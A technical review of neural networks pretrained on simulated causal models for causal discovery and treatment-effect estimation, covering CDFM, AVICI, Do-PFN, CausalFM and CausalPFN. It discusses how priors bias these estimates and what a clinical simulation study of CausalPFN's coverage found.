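CDFM has the broadest prior of the group. Qiao, Cai and colleagues (*CDFM*, 2026) simulated measurement error, rounding, missing values and hidden variables, in datasets of 50 to 4,096 rows. On 15 families of test data, CDFM's average F1 was 0.58 at 1,000 rows, against 0.49 for PC, a classical algorithm that tests for conditional independence. Most of those families also appear in CDFM's training prior, so the test mainly measures breadth and is weak evidence of how the model performs on unfamiliar data.

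### A network inside a classical search

Before these models, Sypniewski, Olko and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks*, had given the network a smaller job. Their method splits the rows in two and scores a candidate graph G by

score(G) = sum over variables of log p(held-out values | values of the variable's causes in G) − λ × (number of arrows)

TabPFN, the pretrained network for ordinary prediction, estimates each probability, and a search procedure looks for the graph with the highest score. With enough data, accurate probabilities and a small enough λ, the highest-scoring graph belongs to the true equivalence class. This older guarantee still holds because the network only supplies probabilities, and the graph is selected by the search.

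The usual alternative is to train a small network on each dataset to estimate these probabilities. On 125 rows of five variables, that approach ranked an average of 3,137 wrong graphs above the true one, while TabPFN ranked fewer than one above it. On simulated graphs with ten variables and 20 arrows, the full method made 1.4 errors, compared with 18.4 for PC. In the light tunnel, however, it made 44 errors and PC made 38. Sypniewski and colleagues suspect that TabPFN's training simulations resemble their synthetic data but not the physical system. The guarantee assumes accurate probabilities, so it does not apply when a mismatched prior makes them inaccurate.

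A scientist may want the equations as well as the graph. Mahajan, Gladrow and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Inference of Causal Models via Conditional Fixed-Point Iterations*, trained a network called Cond-FiP that takes a dataset and its causal graph and returns the function that produces each variable. It assumes additive noise, so finding a variable's function is equivalent to working out its noise in every row. A user can then fix one variable and use the functions to compute the effects on the others. Cond-FiP performed about as well as methods that train afresh on each dataset, including on shifted data, and better when data were scarce. But it needs the correct graph, and one with a third of its arrows missing would give it the wrong inputs for many of the functions.

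### What AVICI learned from simulated genes

Some sciences have simulators built from knowledge of the field, and these might provide a better prior than random equations. In *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning*, Lorch, Sussex and colleagues (2022) tried such a simulator for gene regulation. Their network, AVICI, alternates attention across rows and columns as CSIvA does, then outputs a probability for every possible arrow at once.

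One version was trained on SERGIO, a simulator of gene activity in single cells. SERGIO describes each gene's activity with a stochastic differential equation, in which S-shaped curves link the level of a regulating gene to the rate at which it switches others on or off. It runs until gene activity settles, then samples cells of several types. It simulates a knockout by setting one gene's production to zero. Each interventional dataset was half knockout cells and half undisturbed cells.

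For the shifted test, Lorch and colleagues drew SERGIO's parameters from much wider ranges and added the measurement noise of different sequencing technologies. AVICI clearly outperformed the existing algorithms, and no other method produced plausible graphs from the noisy data. This is good evidence that a network can learn a specialized domain and handle new settings within it. But SERGIO also generated the test data, so the test didn't cover any biology that the simulator leaves out.

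Generic training did not carry over to data from SERGIO. On ten simulated genes, the hybrid of Sypniewski and colleagues made 31.6 errors, PC made 30.9 and a neural method that trains on each dataset made 29.1. These differences were within the margin of error. SERGIO is still used both to train and to test models. For example, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated gene data for *CauScale* with a slightly modified version of AVICI's code.

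AVICI did poorly on data from real cells. When Guan and colleagues ran it on measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in human immune cells, it predicted seven arrows, two of which were among the 20 in the experts' graph. The data did not include gene activity, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well a network trained on SERGIO would do with real knockouts.

### Two errors with different remedies

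When data differ from the simulations a model was trained on, two separate errors can occur. The prior may exclude the process that produced the data, so that even the exact posterior is wrong. The network may also approximate that posterior badly.

Measurement error gives a clear case of a wrong prior. Take the chain X → Y → W, where each variable has variance 1 and each arrow a coefficient of 0.8. X and W have a correlation of 0.64, and X carries no further information about W once Y is known. Now suppose that an instrument records Y with an added error of variance 0.25. The correlation of the recorded Y with each of the others falls from 0.8 to 0.8/√1.25, or about 0.716. The correlation between X and W that remains after adjusting for the recorded Y is

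(0.64 − 0.716²) / (1 − 0.716²) ≈ 0.26

With 1,000 rows, chance alone would rarely produce a value above 0.06. If the prior assumes perfect measurement, the exact posterior will therefore favour an arrow between X and W that doesn't exist. More data will only increase the probability of that arrow, and a better network would still predict it.

An analyst can tell the errors apart by running a slow computation with the same prior on the same data. For linear Gaussian models with standard priors, a formula gives the probability of the data under each graph, so a computer can score all 29,281 graphs on five variables. Larger problems need a sampling method such as MCMC. If the network and the slow method agree on a wrong graph, the error comes from the prior. If they disagree, the network is approximating badly, and more training or a larger model may help. Both errors can occur together. The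 comparison is much harder for a simulator like SERGIO, which has no usable formula for the probability of its data.

The tests described so far compare a network's output with the truth, so they measure both errors at once. These tests include a small check in which Zhu and colleagues compared TabPFN-CFM's predictions with the exact distributions of a known model. The predicted outcomes matched well, but the network gave a probability of 0.46 to an arrow between two independent variables.

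Qiao and colleagues came closer to separating the errors. Using linear Gaussian data on five variables, they calculated the best possible score for a method that knows every conditional independence and guesses the causal directions that these don't determine. A copy of CDFM with extra training on this same family of data came close to that score with 100 rows, so the result shows a good approximation only on familiar data.

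### Checks for unfamiliar data

Simulation-based inference, the wider field that trains networks on simulated data, has a common check for whether real data differ from the simulations, and the BayesFlow software includes a version of it. The program reduces each dataset, simulated or real, to a list of summary numbers and measures how far the real summary lies from the simulated ones. An analyst might flag any dataset that lies farther away than 95% of the simulated ones do. A laboratory with 200 datasets that match the simulations would then get about ten false alarms.

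Such a check can catch data that look different from the simulations if the summary numbers capture the difference. It is therefore mainly useful for warning that the network may be approximating badly. It can miss a wrong prior, as with the two-variable Gaussian models. In the measurement-error example, the three recorded variables have exactly the correlations that an error-free model with a real arrow from X to W would produce, so the data pass the check if the simulator includes that model. A failed check can also be harmless, because a new noise distribution may leave the evidence about direction intact.

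DAG-FM's sixth expert handles both unfamiliar cases and every variable without causes, so a user can't tell from the router's choice of that expert whether a case is unfamiliar.

### Hidden causes, feedback and selection

Observational studies often involve hidden common causes, which DAG-FM's prior excludes. TabPFN-CFM and CDFM can report them, which is an improvement, but the data are often not enough to determine the causal structure. Qiao and colleagues tested a specially trained copy of CDFM on pairs of variables that always shared a hidden cause. The model had to predict whether there was also an arrow between the two variables and, if so, its direction. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The model recognized up to 86% of the pairs without an arrow, but at most 66% of those with one.

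Feedback, where two quantities influence each other, is common in biology and economics. If X and Y form a loop, neither is a leaf, but DAG-FM must treat one as a leaf and can draw at most one of the two arrows. Zhu and colleagues leave loops to future work. Lorch and colleagues define causal structure in a way that allows loops, and AVICI can in principle return both arrows if its simulator produces such systems.

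Selection is harder to represent. When a dataset is selected on a collider, as in the British COVID-19 testing, two variables can be associated even though neither causes the other and they share no cause. Both an arrow and the symbol for a hidden common cause would be wrong here. CDFM's training data contain missing values, but the simulator deletes values completely at random, which can't create this kind of association.

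### What a broader prior costs

Simulating more of these problems in the training data helps. CDFM, whose training data included measurement error, scored an F1 of 0.59 on data with such error, against 0.52 for the best competing method. For a laboratory that doesn't know which equations govern its data, one broadly trained network is probably a better first choice than an algorithm whose assumptions may not hold.

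A broad prior lowers accuracy where a narrower assumption would have been right. On linear data, CDFM's F1 was 0.67, while DirectLiNGAM, which assumes linearity, reached 0.76. A broader prior also includes more ambiguous pairs like the Gumbel example. This follows from a theorem, restated by Qiao and colleagues, that any joint distribution of two variables fits both causal directions if the equations can take any form.

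Telling two causal models apart takes more rows of data when they fit the data almost equally well. If the true model beats its closest wrong rival by an average of 0.01 in log probability per row, about 460 rows are enough to move from even odds to 100 to 1 in its favour, because 460 × 0.01 is 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. If a broader prior adds a rival that is only 0.001 behind, the same confidence takes about 4,600 rows. That is more than many laboratories have, and more than any dataset in CDFM's training had.

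## Do-PFN: what a model reports when the data cannot settle the answer

When several causal models fit a dataset equally well, CSIvA and DAG-FM still return a single graph. Do-PFN predicts the outcome of an intervention without producing a graph. Its prediction is a probability distribution, so it can at least show that the answer is uncertain.

### Training on simulated interventions

In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict what would happen to a person or other subject with and without a treatment. The user supplies an observational table, marks the treatment and the outcome, and describes the new subject, but does not supply a causal graph. Training follows the usual PFN cycle, on millions of simulated causal models with random graphs of up to ten variables. To compute each variable, the program takes a weighted sum of its causes, then squares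 the sum, replaces it with zero if it is negative, or passes it through an S-shaped curve, and finally adds noise. The observational tables have 10 to 2,200 rows. To produce the correct answers, the program simulates new subjects from the same model, records their characteristics, sets each subject's treatment to 0 or 1 and computes the outcome. The network has to predict that outcome from the table, the subject's characteristics and the chosen treatment.

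The estimated effect for a subject is the predicted mean under do(T = 1) minus the predicted mean under do(T = 0). Training took 48 hours on one graphics card.

Robertson and colleagues also trained a control network, Dont-PFN, on the same prior but with observational outcomes as the target. It predicted the results of interventions significantly worse than Do-PFN did, so Do-PFN had learned more than how to predict observational outcomes.

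### The case for averaging over causal models

An analyst who commits to one graph gets an interval that takes the graph for granted. If the graph is wrong, nothing in the interval shows it. Do-PFN's prior covers many graphs, including some with hidden confounders, and the ideal output averages over all of them:

p(y | do(t), x, D) = sum over causal models of p(y | do(t), x, model) × p(model | x, D)

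Here x stands for the subject's characteristics and D for the table. Models that fit the data badly get little weight, and models that fit equally well keep their relative weights from the prior. As with other PFNs, training pushes the network's output towards this ideal. Robertson and colleagues add that their proof of this does not mean every effect can be estimated. They hope the output will be suitably uncertain when the effect is not identifiable.

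Do-PFN was tested on six kinds of simulated problem, with 100 datasets of each. In one kind, a hidden confounder makes the effect unidentifiable. Do-PFN's output was much more spread out on those datasets, and its intervals contained the simulated outcomes about as often as they should. On the identifiable problems, the intervals were slightly too wide. Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions better on average than the ordinary regression models did, and came close to a method that received the true causal graph.

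This is good evidence that the network approximates the average well on familiar data, but weaker evidence about real data, because the test problems used the same three kinds of function as the training prior. The noise added to each variable also had a standard deviation of only about 0.05 on average, compared with between 1 and 3 for the variables at the top of the graph. Nearly noiseless curves contain many clues about causal structure, and Robertson and colleagues suspect that Do-PFN used them to narrow down the effect despite the hidden confounder.

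The Do-PFN paper also tests the model on two real datasets, on smartphone sales and law school grades. Nobody knows the true effects in either, so a causal model was fitted to each using a widely accepted graph, and its predictions were treated as the truth. Do-PFN came closer to those predictions than its competitors. This shows that Do-PFN can reproduce a conventional analysis without being given the graph, but not that the conventional analysis was right.

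### The Gaussian example continued

In the two-variable Gaussian example, setting X to 1 gives Y a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.36 if X causes Y. If Y causes X, Y keeps its mean of 0 and variance of 1. The ideal prediction is a mixture of these two distributions, weighted by the probability of each causal direction.

| Weight on "X causes Y" | Mean of Y under do(X = 1) | 95% interval for one outcome |
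|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 | −0.4 to 2.0 |
| 80% | 0.64 | −1.2 to 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.4 | −1.6 to 2.0 |
| 0% | 0 | −2.0 to 2.0 |

A mean of 0.4 or 0.64 is wrong under both models. The mean changes from one value to the other because the developer changed the simulator, while the data stayed the same.

Collecting more data does not help if the prior treats the two models' parameters symmetrically. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the data are the prior odds times the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the data. That ratio is 1 for thirty rows and for three million. (Do-PFN itself has a binary treatment and no straight-line relations in its prior, so this example illustrates the principle and is not a test of that network.)

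Reuter, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *Use What You Know*, ran such a test on their own network. They generated data from Y = 0.25T + Gaussian noise, and the network's predictions matched an equal mixture of the two causal directions.

They also mention an exception to the rule about more data. Many simulators draw the distribution of the cause separately from the equation for the effect, and a prior built this way can favour one direction even when both fit the data. Suppose a simulator produces covariances like those in the example four times as often with X as the cause as with Y. As rows accumulate, the weights would move from 50:50 towards 80:20 and stay there. The data help to identify the true covariance matrix, but the 80:20 split comes from the simulator.

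Adding a third model, in which a hidden Z causes both variables, has a similar effect. If the prior gives all three models equal weight, the mean falls to 0.27.

A wide interval therefore shows that the data and the prior together do not settle the answer. Its centre reflects the prior, so a scientist should not report that centre as an estimate of the effect.

The width of the intervals can also mislead. The intervals in the table are for a single outcome, so they include the ordinary variation between subjects. With equal weights the interval is 3.6 wide, which is narrower than the 3.9 for someone who knows for certain that Y causes X. The mixture also has only one peak, so a plot of it would not show that it combines two incompatible accounts. Robertson and colleagues found a version of this problem in one of the identifiable cases, where Do-PFN's output was also very uncertain, and they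 attributed this to noise in the outcome. Someone making a decision about X needs to know that its effect on the mean of Y is either 0.8 or 0, but subtracting Do-PFN's two predicted means would give only 0.4.

The good coverage in the tests also depends on the prior. Intervals from an equal mixture have the right coverage across a collection of problems in which each direction is true half the time. In a field where one direction is much more common, the intervals can have the wrong coverage no matter how well the network has learned its task.

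### Requiring an identifiable setting

Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, object to Do-PFN because an estimate like 0.4 never improves. They want estimates to converge to the true effect as the number of rows grows, and they prove that a prior cannot guarantee this if it gives any weight to models that fit the same observational data but imply a different effect, unless the differences happen to cancel out.

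Their alternative, CausalFM, trains a separate network for each of three settings in which the effect is identifiable according to theory. The user has to choose the setting. The last column below shows how the effect could be calculated from the data if every relation were linear.

| Setting | What the user must believe | Effect in the linear case |
|---|---|---|
| Back-door | The measured variables account for all confounding | Slope of the outcome on the treatment, after adjusting for those variables |
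| Front-door | A hidden confounder may exist, but the treatment works only through a measured intermediate variable, which the confounder does not affect directly | Slope of the intermediate on the treatment, times slope of the outcome on the intermediate after adjusting for the treatment |
| Instrumental variable | A measured variable changes the treatment, has no other route to the outcome and is unrelated to the hidden confounder | Slope of the outcome on that variable, divided by slope of the treatment on it |

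For example, suppose random invitations to a clinic raise the share of people taking a drug by 50 percentage points and lower average blood pressure by 2 units. If the invitations affect blood pressure only through the drug, and the drug has the same effect on everyone, then the drug lowers blood pressure by 4 units. Hidden differences between people who take the drug and people who don't cannot bias this estimate, because the invitations were random.

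In simulated data with a yes-or-no instrument, CausalFM's typical error on individual effects was 0.42, against 0.52 for Do-PFN and 0.43 for the best conventional method. In the front-door setting, the errors were 0.85, 1.27 and 0.89. CausalFM's small leads over the conventional methods are well within the variation between datasets. Do-PFN's errors are larger partly because a user can mark the treatment column but cannot tell the network that another column is an instrument. The comparison with Do-PFN therefore mostly measures how much a correct assumption reduces error.

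CausalFM has no protection against a wrong assumption. A back-door network that received the Gaussian data with X as the treatment should return 0.8, with an interval for the effect that shrinks as rows are added, even if Y causes X or a hidden Z causes both. Ma and colleagues leave the choice of setting to the user's knowledge of the field, and recommend a sensitivity analysis to anyone who doubts that choice. Their theorem shows that a network cannot be guaranteed to converge without such an assumption, which is a sound criticism of the centre of Do-PFN's interval but not of its width. Scientists often don't know which setting they are in, and when they don't, a wide interval is the more accurate answer.

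### Supplying part of the graph

Many scientists know only some of the causal relations among their variables. Reuter and colleagues built a network that accepts this partial knowledge. For each ordered pair of variables, the user enters 1 if the first causes the second, directly or through others, −1 if it does not, and 0 if the relation is unknown. In a study of premature babies, for example, the mother's age may affect whether she smokes, but smoking can't affect her age. The relation between two of her medical conditions may be unknown.

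Inside the transformer, a score controls how much information flows to each variable from each of the others. The network raises the score for known causes, lowers it for variables the user has ruled out as causes, and leaves it unchanged for the rest. It learns the size of these adjustments during training. For each training dataset, the program hid a random share of the known causal relations, so one network can handle anything from a complete set of relations to none.

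On the pair Y = 0.25T + noise, the network returned the correct distribution only when it received the right causal direction. When it received the wrong one, nothing in the data could have corrected the error.

Reuter and colleagues then used 100,000 simulated datasets with more complicated equations to compare wrong entries with missing ones. Predictions worsened quickly as the share of reversed entries grew, but only gradually when the same share was set to "unknown". The Gaussian example suggests that this is because a missing entry only reduces the true model's weight in the average, while a wrong entry can remove that model altogether. A scientist who is unsure about a relation should therefore mark it "unknown".

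Even complete and correct information improved the predictions only slightly on average. In most of the simulated models, setting the treatment led to nearly the same outcomes as observing it. A statistical test found a difference in 12.6% of 10,000 models, and it would have flagged about 5% by chance if no differences existed. Most of the benefit came from the 20% of datasets where the difference was largest, so partial graphs may be more useful in strongly confounded fields than the average suggests.

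The more serious limitation is that the prior contains no hidden variables. Suppose a scientist measured X before Y and correctly enters that Y does not cause X. In the Gaussian example, either X causes Y or a hidden Z causes both. The network's prior includes only the first possibility, so its ideal answer moves from 0.4 to 0.8. If Z is the real explanation, the true effect is 0, and the correct information has made the answer less accurate and more confident.

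### Can a search for an estimator replace identifiability?

The classical definition of identifiability can seem too strict for practical work, because it demands a unique answer and assumes unlimited data. Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026), in *Computational Identifiability*, propose an alternative that an analyst can test by simulation. The analyst chooses a prior over causal models, a class of estimators, a sample size, an error tolerance ε and an allowed failure rate δ. The effect is computationally identifiable if some estimator in the class satisfies

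P(|estimate − true effect| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability runs over causal models and datasets from the prior. To look for such an estimator, the analyst trains a network on simulated datasets and counts how often it lands within ε of the truth on new ones. With δ = 0.05, it has to succeed 95% of the time.

This is useful for planning a study, since the classical definition would not tell a researcher how many experimental and observational rows to collect. In one simulation with a hidden confounder, Bynum and colleagues varied the share of rows that came from experiments. Adding experimental rows helped a lot, especially when confounding was strong, but a table with only experimental rows did worse than one with none. The experiments had set the treatment between −1 and 1, while the question was about raising it by one unit from its natural level, and only the observational rows showed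 those levels.

The Gaussian example shows what happens to the classical worry. Leave aside sampling error, and let the effect be 0.8 or 0.

- With equal weights and a tolerance of 0.1, the best estimator guesses one of the two values and is right half the time. The effect fails the 95% test.
- With equal weights and a tolerance of 0.4, an estimator that always answers 0.4 passes every time, though neither model has that effect.
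- With weights of 96:4 and a tolerance of 0.1, an estimator that always answers 0.8 passes, though the data contain nothing about the direction.

The new definition measures whether the data and the prior together are enough for a stated purpose. An estimator can pass because of the prior alone, so the definition does not answer the classical worry. Bynum and colleagues acknowledge that every verdict is conditional on the prior. An analyst can check how much that matters by reversing the prior weights and testing the same estimator again. In the 96:4 case, the estimator's success rate would drop from 96% to 4%. An estimator that passes under both sets of weights is more likely to be using the data.

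Failure to find an estimator is also weak evidence that none exists. On one task, a simple network explained 47% of the variation in individual effects, while a network with attention explained 89%. In the same series of experiments, increasing the table from 100 to 1,000 rows made some estimates of individual effects much worse. Extra rows do not remove information, so the problem must have been in the network or its training.

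Bynum and colleagues also estimate the chance of success for a new dataset as the share of the network's predicted distribution that lies within ε of its median. This estimate doesn't require knowing the true effect, but it relies on the same network and prior, and they have tested it only on data from that prior.

### Reliability scores learned from a simulator

A network can also learn to output a direct warning. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (Talupula and Sharma, 2026) describes TCPFN, a network built at the company ProfitOps for data such as factory sensor readings. Along with each effect estimate, TCPFN outputs the probability that the true effect is zero, a score for hidden confounding and the probability that the effect is identifiable. The correct labels for training come from the simulator that generated each dataset.

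On simulated data from its own prior, TCPFN distinguished zero from nonzero effects with 94% accuracy. The network failed completely at detecting zero effects until Talupula and Sharma changed the simulator to include datasets in which the treatment and the outcome were unrelated.

It was less successful at naming the type of causal structure, with an accuracy of 68% across four classes. Talupula and Sharma compare this with 25% for random guessing. But half of the simulated datasets belonged to a single class, so always naming that class would have scored about 50%.

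The identifiability score has a limit that training cannot remove. The three Gaussian models produce the same data, so they must get the same score, whichever one is true and whatever the scientist knows about the variables. Talupula and Sharma also make this point. They call the scores learned heuristics, say they have not tested the scores on structures outside the training prior, and advise against relying on them for high-stakes decisions.

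The network may also have learned to treat a very strong association as a sign of no effect, because one group of simulated training datasets combined unusually strong confounding with a true effect of zero. It could then discount a large, real effect. The scores are probably best used to decide which relations an engineer should check first.

### Reporting a range

Partial identification means that the data restrict an effect to a range but cannot narrow it further. A sensitivity analysis calculates that range for a stated amount of hidden confounding.

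The Gaussian example can show how this works if X came before Y, which rules out an effect of Y on X. Let Z be a possible hidden cause of both. Write a for the share of X's variance that Z explains, and b for the share that Z explains of the variance in Y left over after accounting for X. In a linear model, the observed slope of 0.8 can differ from the true effect by at most

0.6 × √(ab / (1 − a))

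where 0.6 is the standard deviation of Y that X leaves unexplained.

| Largest value allowed for a and b | Range for the effect of X on Y |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 to 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 to 1.22 |
| 0.72 | −0.02 to 1.62 |

In the version of the example where Z causes both variables and X has no effect, a = 0.8 and b = 0.44. These values shift the slope by exactly 0.8.

In *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026) trained a network to return such limits in a single pass for nonlinear data with a yes-or-no treatment. They measure hidden confounding among people with the same measured characteristics, by how much the hidden variable's distribution in those who received a given treatment differs from its distribution in the whole group. The user sets the largest difference allowed.

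Training such a network is harder than training Do-PFN, because a simulated causal model provides the true effect but not the limits. For each simulated model, the program searches for distributions of the hidden variable that make the predicted outcome as high or as low as possible, with a penalty for too much confounding. Varying the penalty produces limits for different amounts of confounding, which are used as training labels. Once trained, the network was orders of magnitude faster than methods that repeat the calculation for every question, so a user can try many levels of confounding.

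The network built by Javurek and colleagues outputs one distribution for the lower limit of the effect and another for the upper. With more data, each distribution should become narrower while the gap between the limits remains, so a scientist can see which part of the uncertainty a larger study could reduce. They considered predicting a distribution for the effect itself and taking an interval from that, as a user of Do-PFN might, but decided against it because the data cannot show where the effect lies between the limits. Any distribution inside the limits would therefore come entirely from the prior, as the means of 0.4 and 0.64 do in the Gaussian example.

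The network can still approximate the limits badly on data unlike its simulations. The user also has to choose how much confounding to allow, because the data don't determine it. That choice depends on the subject matter, so colleagues can debate it. In the linear example, they could ask whether any unmeasured variable is likely to explain half of the variation in X.

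## CausalPFN on simulated clinical studies

CausalPFN assumes there is no hidden confounding, whereas a sensitivity analysis allows for some. When that assumption is true, the average treatment effect is identifiable, but the network's estimate may still be inaccurate, or its interval too wide or too narrow. In March 2026, epidemiologists at Sorbonne University published a test of CausalPFN's estimates and intervals on simulated studies in which every identification assumption holds.

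### Training without hidden confounders

In *CausalPFN*, Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) make each training dataset from an ordinary table, either synthetic or one of 337 real tables from a public library.

1. The program picks some columns as the subjects' characteristics, x.
2. It picks two other columns and relabels them μ₀ and μ₁, the expected outcomes without and with treatment.
3. It draws a random function of x, converts the result to a probability, and uses that probability to decide whether each row gets the treatment.
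4. It shows the network only the outcome under the treatment that the row received, with or without added noise.

In every training dataset, the chance of treatment depends only on characteristics that the network receives, so there are no unmeasured confounders. The procedure also avoids the need for scarce real causal data, because any two columns of a real table can serve as the outcomes with and without treatment.

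For each subject and treatment, CausalPFN outputs a probability for each of 1,024 narrow ranges in which the expected outcome might lie. The mean of this distribution is the point estimate, and averaging the difference between the two treatments' estimates, μ₁ − μ₀, over all subjects gives the average treatment effect. The intervals come from random draws from the same distributions. CausalPFN's intervals should keep shrinking as a study grows, because they are for an expected outcome rather than for one person's outcome, as Do-PFN's are.

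Balazadeh and colleagues prove that the exact posterior mean converges to the truth for almost every causal model in the prior if the prior contains only identifiable effects. The theorem concerns unlimited data, so it doesn't establish how accurate an interval from 1,000 patients will be. In their simulations, the intervals for individual effects contained the truth at least as often as they should when the training and test data used the same family of functions. When a network was trained on polynomials and tested on sine waves, or the reverse, its intervals contained the truth far less often than they should.

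The remedy is to flatten the output distributions until the intervals for the expected outcome contain the right share of people's actual outcomes. Actual outcomes vary more than expected ones, so this tends to make the intervals too wide, which is the safer error. The rule is awkward for yes-or-no outcomes, because an interval of 5% to 20% for a patient's risk can be good and still contain neither 0 nor 1, the only values the outcome can take.

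### Two scenarios from patient records

In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026) built one scenario from the records of 570 patients who had an endoscopic examination of the bile and pancreatic ducts. The treatment was a cut in the muscle around the pancreatic duct, and the outcome was pancreatitis afterwards. The confounders were hospital, age, sex and a disorder of that muscle, each reduced to two values, which gave 14 patient profiles. The other scenario used data from 2,260 women with breast cancer. The treatment was chemotherapy, and the outcome was death or recurrence within five years. Eight confounders gave 98 patient profiles.

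To simulate a patient, the program draws a profile at its real frequency, assigns the treatment with the probability recorded for that profile, and draws the outcome at the rate recorded for that profile and treatment. The true effects, which follow from the same rates, are about 6 percentage points for pancreatitis and 10 for breast cancer. The paper prints the pancreatitis effect as −0.062, but its table of probabilities implies an increase of about that size. Mourao and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets at each of three sample sizes.

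Confounding hid almost all of the effect in both scenarios. Among the real women, 46.3% of those who had chemotherapy died or relapsed, compared with 46.0% of the others. But 66% of the chemotherapy group had cancer in their lymph nodes, compared with 38% of the others, so the two groups started with different risks.

Two conventional methods can correct for this. In g-computation, the analyst fits a model that predicts the outcome from treatment and patient characteristics, uses it to predict every patient's outcome with and without treatment, and averages the differences. The earlier kidney-stone calculation was a simple case that used the success rates for each stone size as the model.

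Treatment weighting models the choice of treatment instead. It counts each patient 1/p times, where p is the probability that someone with the same characteristics would get the treatment that patient got. About 24% of patients with small kidney stones had open surgery, so each of them counts about four times, and together they represent all the patients with small stones. Both methods give the same adjusted rates for the kidney stones.

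The table compares CausalPFN with g-computation based on logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. Errors are averages over the 1,000 datasets, in percentage points.

| Scenario | Patients | CausalPFN: coverage of 95% intervals | Logistic g-computation: coverage | CausalPFN: error | No adjustment: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatitis | 200 | 76.3% | 94.5% | 3.0 | 5.9 |
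| Pancreatitis | 500 | 67.4% | 94.7% | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Pancreatitis | 1,000 | 54.3% | 94.5% | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| Breast cancer | 200 | 67.1% | 93.5% | 3.0 | 10.8 |
| Breast cancer | 500 | 69.7% | 95.2% | 1.9 | 10.4 |
| Breast cancer | 1,000 | 67.6% | 95.4% | 2.0 | 10.5 |

This result is surprisingly poor, because CausalPFN had the best average rank for individual effects in its developers' own benchmarks. The logistic model was even at a disadvantage, because it left out interactions in the simulated data.

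### Wrong centre, narrow interval

In the pancreatitis scenario, CausalPFN removed only about half of the confounding bias at every sample size. Adding patients narrowed its intervals but did not reduce the error, so the intervals contained the true effect less often.

CausalPFN's intervals were both too narrow and off-centre, and the published figures are enough to separate the two faults. At 1,000 patients, its estimates had a standard deviation of about 2.25 points across datasets. A correctly centred 95% interval would have to extend 1.96 standard deviations, or 4.4 points, to either side. CausalPFN's extended about 3.25 points, which would give 85% coverage if the interval were centred correctly. But its centre was also off by 3.1 points, nearly the whole half-width, so the truth typically lay close to the edge of the interval and fell outside it almost half the time.

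Mourao and colleagues checked this directly by removing the average error and recalculating coverage. It rose to 84.2% in the pancreatitis scenario, but only from 67.6% to 73.7% in the breast cancer scenario. The low coverage there was therefore mostly due to intervals that were too narrow.

Mourao and colleagues did not trace the cause of the narrowness, but one possible source is the step from individual patients to an average. CausalPFN returns a separate distribution for each patient, and these don't show whether the errors for different patients are correlated. Suppose the uncertainty about each patient's effect has a standard deviation of 0.2. For 1,000 patients, the standard deviation of the average is 0.006 if the errors are independent, because they mostly cancel, but remains 0.2 if the errors are identical. Any interval for the average effect therefore depends on an assumption about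 how correlated the errors are. The developers' calibration tests would not have exposed a bad assumption, because they looked at individual effects.

Flattening the output distributions would widen the intervals but leave most of the bias. With that bias, an interval from 1,000 patients in the pancreatitis scenario would have to be about 13.5 points wide to reach 95% coverage, compared with 9.1 points for logistic g-computation.

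### A prior that expects weak confounding

Why would a network trained to remove confounding leave half of it? Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, propose an explanation that they call prior-induced confounding bias. (Balazadeh is also the first author of the CausalPFN paper.) They measure confounding by

Δ = true average effect − raw difference in mean outcome between treated and untreated

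in standard deviations of the outcome. They drew 512 large datasets from the priors of TabPFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM, and in each case the values of Δ were heavily concentrated around zero.

CausalPFN's recipe for generating training data may explain this. The program draws the function that decides treatment without regard to the outcome columns, so treatment and outcome seldom depend strongly on the same characteristics. Doctors, by contrast, tend to choose a treatment because of the patient's prognosis, as with chemotherapy and lymph nodes. A Bayesian estimate under the program's prior starts near the raw difference and moves away only as far as the data support.

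In a simple model, the bias shrinks quickly as data accumulate. Suppose the prior for the amount of confounding is Gaussian, centred on zero with standard deviation s, and an estimate of that amount from the data alone would have standard error e. The posterior mean then leaves a share e² / (s² + e²) of the confounding in place. If the share is a half with 200 patients, it should be a sixth with 1,000, because e² falls fivefold. With the very flexible models that PFNs imitate, the bias can fade more slowly or not at all. Melnychuk and colleagues can't calculate its size for a real PFN, because neither the prior nor the network has a usable formula.

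The theory only partly fits the clinical result. It predicts the direction of the error and allows for a bias that stays at half as the sample grows from 200 patients to 1,000. But Melnychuk and colleagues also say that CausalPFN may be roughly free of this bias when Δ is below 0.25 in size. The confounding was about 0.18 standard deviations of the outcome for pancreatitis and 0.21 for breast cancer. Both values are below 0.25, yet CausalPFN left some of the bias in each scenario, and a larger share in the one with weaker confounding. A shortage of confounded datasets in the prior also does not, by itself, explain why the intervals were still too narrow after recentring.

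CausalPFN's estimates could also be shrinking towards "no effect" rather than "no confounding", and these scenarios cannot rule that out. Because the raw differences were almost zero, both kinds of shrinkage would give estimates near zero. Some prediction models shrink towards "no effect" because they treat the treatment column as one weak predictor among many. A scenario with a large raw difference and no true effect would distinguish the two explanations. The yes-or-no data may also have been unlike most of CausalPFN's training tables.

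### Correcting the posterior

The repair that Melnychuk and colleagues suggest starts from a classical formula, augmented inverse probability of treatment weighting (A-IPTW). It needs a model of the outcome and a model of the treatment:

effect = average over patients of [ μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) + (T − π(x)) / (π(x)(1 − π(x))) × (Y − μ_T(x)) ]

Here π(x) is the predicted probability of treatment, T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, and μ_T(x) is the predicted outcome under the treatment the patient received. The first two terms are g-computation. The fraction equals 1/π(x) for a treated patient and −1/(1 − π(x)) for an untreated one, so the last term applies treatment weighting to the prediction errors.

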